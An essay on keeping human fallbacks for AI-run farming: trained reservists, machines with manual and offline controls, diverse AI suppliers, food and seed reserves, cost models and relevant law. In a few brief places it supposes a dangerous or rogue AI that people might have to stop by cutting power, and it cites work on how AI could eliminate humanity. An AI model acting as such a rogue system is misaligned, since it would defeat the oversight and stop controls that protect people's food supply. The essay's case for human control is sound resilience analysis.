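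Reserves of trained people would help farms that no longer have workers to practise manual skills. Britain's Women's Land Army had more than 80,000 members at its peak in the Second World War. Many had a few weeks' training or none, but they worked under farmers who knew the job. The Blue Star, a voluntary defence organisation in Sweden, is a small modern equivalent that trains people to look after farm animals in a crisis.

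Growing enough wheat to feed the United States with 1975 machinery would take about 250,000 workers. If half of them were reservists who trained for five days a year at $250 a day, their pay would total about $156 million a year, or less than 50 cents per American. The country would also need instructors and suitable tractors, which could easily cost more than the reservists' pay. Five days a year would probably be enough to maintain tractor-driving skills, but not to learn how to tell when a field is ready to plant.

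Apprenticeships could teach that kind of judgement because they last for years. In Germany, trainee farmers usually spend three years working on farms and attending a vocational school. Such schemes may need subsidies because, in Ide's model, beginners work in exchange for training, and their work is worth less once machines do it better. An apprentice on a driverless farm might learn only to watch a screen, so a subsidy should require apprentices to spend time driving the machinery themselves. No trial has compared apprentices who drive the machinery with those who only monitor it.

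In a 2020 research agenda on AI and human survival, Andrew Critch and David Krueger proposed monitoring human abilities as people come to rely on AI. For farming, this could be fairly cheap. Testing 400 randomly chosen farmers would show what share could set up a planter unaided, to within about five percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a fall from 80% to 70%. At $1,000 a test, this would cost $400,000. But monitoring doesn't restore skills, and a government could ignore the results for years because harvests were still good.

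### Machines that people can still run

Trained people need machines they can control. The obvious requirement is a seat and a steering wheel, which add little to the price of a large tractor but much more to that of a small field robot, which may be cheap because it has no cab. A plug-in hand controller could be a reasonable substitute if it also let the operator control the seed and fertiliser, which some Australian farmers couldn't do during the 2023 satellite outage.

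An offline mode would let a machine work without its maker's servers, using maps, software and licences stored on board. A farmer could test this by disconnecting the machine for a week each winter. An offline mode wouldn't help if the AI itself were dangerous, so the machine would still need manual controls.

Using several unrelated AI suppliers reduces the risk of losing all food production at once. If one AI runs every farm and has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the country has a 1% chance of losing all its production that year. If four unrelated AIs each run a quarter of the farms, with the same 1% chance of failing, the average loss is the same, but when a failure happens it will nearly always affect only a quarter of production. A country can get through a loss of that size by feeding less grain to animals.

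Governments could encourage a variety of suppliers through competition law or by buying from smaller firms, and farmers would pay for some of it through higher prices. But it is hard to tell whether suppliers are unrelated. The attackers who heated French supermarket fridges, for example, reached more than one brand of controller. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that recovery arrangements may depend on the infrastructure they are supposed to replace, so a drill should disconnect the backup from that infrastructure too.

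Asaf Tzachor and his co-authors want to catch problems before farms depend on the machines. Their main proposal is the "digital sandbox", a closely monitored farm where developers can test AI before selling it widely. One of their examples is Hands Free Hectare at Harper Adams University in England, where researchers grow crops with autonomous machines. They also suggest that friendly hackers attack the machines, developers share anonymous reports of what went wrong, and governments lend public land for the trials.

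Sandboxes should be good at finding faults that appear on one farm within a season or two, but they would be much worse at finding faults that appear only when thousands of farms use the same software, or a loss of skill over twenty years.

Tzachor and his co-authors also support data cooperatives, in which farmers own their pooled data and decide who may use it. American examples include the Ag Data Coalition and the Grower Information Services Cooperative. Such cooperatives could make it easier for farmers to switch suppliers, because fifteen years of yield maps would no longer be stuck on one company's platform. However, farmers want payment for their data, and high fees could shut out researchers and small developers.

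They also propose putting ecologists and anthropologists on design teams, so that AI doesn't optimize for yield at the expense of soil or fail to account for how small farmers work. This might produce better advice and preserve more local knowledge. None of their proposals would require a farm to keep a manual fallback.

### Food reserves

Food reserves buy time to retrain people and convert machines. Four European countries have taken different approaches:

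| Country | Grain for people | Who stores it | Who mainly pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | About nine months | A state agency | Energy users, through a levy |
| Switzerland | Three to four months | Private companies | Consumers, through import levies |
| Norway | Three months by 2029 | Private companies | Taxpayers |
| Sweden | Building stocks in 2026–28 | The state, through contracts | Taxpayers |

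Finland kept its grain stores after the Cold War, while Norway closed its own in 2003 because it thought they were no longer needed. It began rebuilding them in 2024 and plans to have 82,500 tonnes by 2029, according to a minister's letter published by Stortinget, the Norwegian parliament. Companies choose where to keep the grain but must release it if the state asks, according to Local 10's *Norway starts stockpiling grain again, citing the pandemic, war and climate change* (2024).

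"Three months" refers only to the grain that Norwegians normally eat in that time, not to all their food. Divided among 5.6 million people, 82,500 tonnes is about 15 kg each, or roughly 550 kcal a day over three months. If people had nothing else to eat, it would feed them for about three and a half weeks. The reserve would help a great deal if imports were late, but it couldn't replace a lost harvest.

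Norway's grain stockpiling plan is also cheap. It costs 63 million kroner a year, according to UkrAgroConsult's *Norway starts stockpiling grain again, citing the pandemic, war and climate change*, or about 11 kroner (a little over a dollar) per Norwegian. Sweden is spending more, with 575 million kronor in its 2026 budget, or about $6 per person. UkrAgroConsult's *Sweden securing emergency grain stocks* reports that Sweden started with its four northernmost counties and will also store critical farm inputs.

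Stored inputs could matter more than stored grain in a long crisis, because a tonne of nitrogen fertiliser can add many tonnes of grain to a harvest. In *Four ways to build a food system that can withstand collapse* (2026), Jasper Verschuur and Paul Behrens recommend stocks of fertiliser and pesticides, and factories that make ammonia using renewable energy. Members of Norway's parliament have proposed emergency stores of seed and six months of food grain by 2030 (Stortinget's *Representantforslag 266 S*). The agriculture minister recommended rejecting the seed stores, partly because the government already supports plant breeding.

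Norway also plans to increase its fuel stocks from 20 days of normal use to 40–45, but the industry minister doesn't want the state to pay (Branæs and Skårdalsmo, 2026, *Dobler norske drivstofflagre*). Farms use only a small part of a country's fuel, so these stocks could keep tractors running for much longer than 45 days if farmers had priority.

Even so, in November 2026 an official commission found that Norway's food system was not sufficiently prepared for major crises and war (Teige, 2026, *Norway’s Food Test*). Another study that month found that emergency plans paid too little attention to how people would get food (Teknisk Ukeblad, 2026, *For lite vekt på folks tilgang til mat i beredskapsplanene*). In a survey of 1,507 adults, only 18% had stored the recommended 20 litres of water per person, and 45% had stored none (Teige, 2026, *The Cost of Being Ready*).

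A country can also plan to change what it grows. During the Second World War, Switzerland roughly doubled its cropland under the Wahlen Plan, and people planted potatoes in parks. It still needed imports, and it had plenty of farmers to direct the work. Researchers have drawn up plans for Argentina and other countries to produce resilient foods such as seaweed, but no country has ever had to scale up these foods in an emergency. Pilot farms and factories would show whether the plans are realistic, and would train some of the staff.

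### Seed vaults and manuals

Reserves of knowledge and seed are meant for longer disasters. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, in the Norwegian Arctic, holds duplicates of more than 1.3 million seed samples from collections around the world. It worked as a backup after the Syrian war cut researchers off from their seed bank near Aleppo. They withdrew copies in 2015, grew them in Lebanon and Morocco, and later returned fresh seed to the vault.

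The vault couldn't supply a country's farmers directly. A typical sample has about 500 seeds, which for wheat weigh roughly 20 grams. If each harvest produced 40 times the seed sown, three seasons would yield about 1.3 tonnes, enough to plant eight or nine hectares. Two more seasons would yield enough for more than 13,000 hectares. The vault therefore protects varieties from disappearing, but farmers who need seed for the next season have to rely on ordinary stocks.

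Archives of practical knowledge are less proven. Open Source Ecology, for example, publishes plans for essential machines that people could build themselves. These plans would be very useful to a mechanic but much less useful to someone who has never welded, because much of the skill is hard to put into writing.

The best way to test instructions is to give them to untrained people and see what they get wrong, as Denkenberger and his co-authors recommend for instructions on making farm tools by hand. Working museums and farms that still use animals are also valuable because people there can teach. A fairly small subsidy could keep more of them open, though they would preserve the skill of ploughing with oxen better than that of running a 1990s combine, and running the combine may be more useful.

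### What preparation might be worth

In *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) estimate the value of such preparation and compare it with that of spending on AI safety. They model a worldwide loss of electricity and industry, perhaps from a solar storm, nuclear weapons or a cyberattack. They also mention that people might cut off electricity deliberately to stop a rogue AI.

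One proposal is to spend roughly $30–50 million on government plans, tested instructions for hand farming, and a backup radio network. The network would cost about $5 million and consist of ten large shortwave stations and 4,000 receivers attached to printers. About 80% of the world's people would live within a day's walk of a receiver. The first message sent would say that there is a plan and nobody should panic.

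They measure the benefit as a share of the value of humanity's whole future, including everyone who might ever live. In simplified form, the calculation is

benefit per dollar = p × T × L × m / C

There are two versions. One uses Denkenberger's estimates and a poll at a 2018 conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. The other uses the estimates of one co-author, the futurist Anders Sandberg. The averages are:

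| Input | Poll and Denkenberger | Sandberg |
|---|---|---|
| p: chance of the disaster each year | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| T: years the preparation lasts | 25 | 20 |
| L: share of the future's value lost in the disaster | 16% | 7% |
| m: share of that loss the preparation prevents | 40% | 3% |
| C: cost | $30 million | $50 million |

Multiplying the first four averages gives a benefit of about 0.5% of the future's value in the first version and 0.004% in the second. The benefit per dollar differs about 200-fold between the two versions, and the largest part of that difference comes from m, which is how well the preparation would work. The full model draws each input from a range and also includes smaller disasters that disable a tenth of industry.

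Both versions give about 99% confidence that the next dollar would do more good on this preparation than on AI safety. For the last dollar of the programme, confidence falls to 88% in the first version and 50% in the second. Denkenberger and colleagues assume that each doubling of spending adds the same benefit, so each extra dollar does less good than the one before. They put spending on this preparation so far at under $100,000, which makes the next dollar 300 times as valuable as the 30 millionth, and they assume that AI safety gets $3 billion. Much of the result therefore comes from how little has been spent on this preparation compared with AI safety. They still think AI safety should get more money in total, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *New Paper on Artificial Intelligence, Solar Storms and Pandemics*.

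The result has several weaknesses:

- The poll recorded the views of an audience that had just heard a talk on the subject. Half of them chose "10% to 100%" for the loss to humanity's future, and the model treats all those answers as 30%.
- Two of the four authors, including Denkenberger, belong to ALLFED, which would be an obvious candidate for the money.
- The robustness test changed only the inputs about industry, and only within the authors' own ranges. It took four to seven pessimistic inputs at once to reverse the result for the next dollar, but the test left the AI safety estimates alone.
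- Nobody has shown that a radio message would prevent panic, or measured how much food people can grow by hand when they have never farmed. Denkenberger and colleagues list the second question as future work.

The model is also a poor guide to a stoppage in which only the AI fails. Phones would still work, so the radios would add almost nothing, and tractors with steering wheels would be much more useful than instructions for making hoes. The argument from neglect probably still applies. If almost nobody has worked on a manual fallback for autonomous farming, the first few million dollars could do a lot of good, and a government could justify the spending by the lives it could save among people already alive, without putting any value on the far future.

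### Small farms or better technology

Some writers want to go beyond reserves and drills and keep many more people farming. Chris Smaje, an English writer and small-scale farmer, argues for local food grown with more human labour. His main opponent is the journalist George Monbiot, who supports making protein from bacteria in factories and returning much farmland to nature in his book *Regenesis* (2022). Both think the global food system is fragile, and they disagree mostly about the remedy.

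In *How not to feed the world*, Smaje (2026) says Monbiot badly underestimated the energy that bacterial protein needs, and that published research has since confirmed the error. He also doubts that higher yields help farmers, poor people or nature when the world already produces more food than it needs. He objects to leaving the food supply to large companies. Monbiot replies that Smaje is "proudly low-yield" about staple crops, and that high yields make it worthwhile to grow food for other people. Smaje answers that yield and profit are different, and that small farms struggle with staples because the margins are thin.

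A 2021 review by Vincent Ricciardi and colleagues supports Smaje's point about yields. It found that smaller farms tend to produce more per hectare, though they usually need more labour. Small farms also have a clear advantage as a safeguard against the loss of skills to automation, because they are more numerous and more varied, and more people learn the work. Protein factories could keep producing through a drought, but they need a reliable power supply and specialist staff, and they would be easy to automate.

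However, small farms don't guarantee a fallback. Norway supports them so generously that public policy accounts for around half of farmers' receipts, yet robots milk the cows that produce more than half of its milk. Supporting small farms is expensive, and the farmers may buy the same machines as everyone else. A country that wanted manual skills could probably get more of them by paying directly for practice drills, apprentices and tractors that people can drive, without asking millions of people to take up farming.

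### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets strict rules for AI that it classes as high-risk, including safety systems in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Food production isn't on that list. Where the rules apply, people must be able to oversee the AI and stop it. New EU machinery rules, which apply from January 2027, also require a way to stop autonomous mobile machines remotely. But no EU rule requires a farm to be able to do a machine's work after stopping it.

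Two other EU laws come closer. One is a cybersecurity law that requires medium and large food processors and wholesalers to plan for backups and recovery. The other lets governments designate large food companies as critical, and those companies must then assess their risks and prepare for disruption. A company could meet these duties by keeping paper forms and trained staff, but it could also use a second computer system. Neither law covers ordinary farms.

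The UK government classes food as critical national infrastructure and must report to Parliament on food security at least every three years. Its main cybersecurity regulations for essential services cover drinking water, energy, transport and health, but not food. The United States also classes food and agriculture as critical infrastructure, but relies largely on voluntary cooperation. A 2022 US law required the federal government to assess catastrophic risks, including those from new technology, and to plan for people's basic needs. The law could lead to a fallback, but it doesn't require any farm to have one.

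California's workplace safety rules have long required an operator at the controls of most self-propelled farm machines, which is perhaps the nearest thing to a legal fallback. The requirement is meant to prevent injuries and probably makes farming more expensive, but it also means that someone on the farm still knows how to drive. Makers of driverless tractors have campaigned to change it. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025 proposes a more deliberate safeguard, a yearly exercise in which government and food companies would rehearse their response to a cyberattack.
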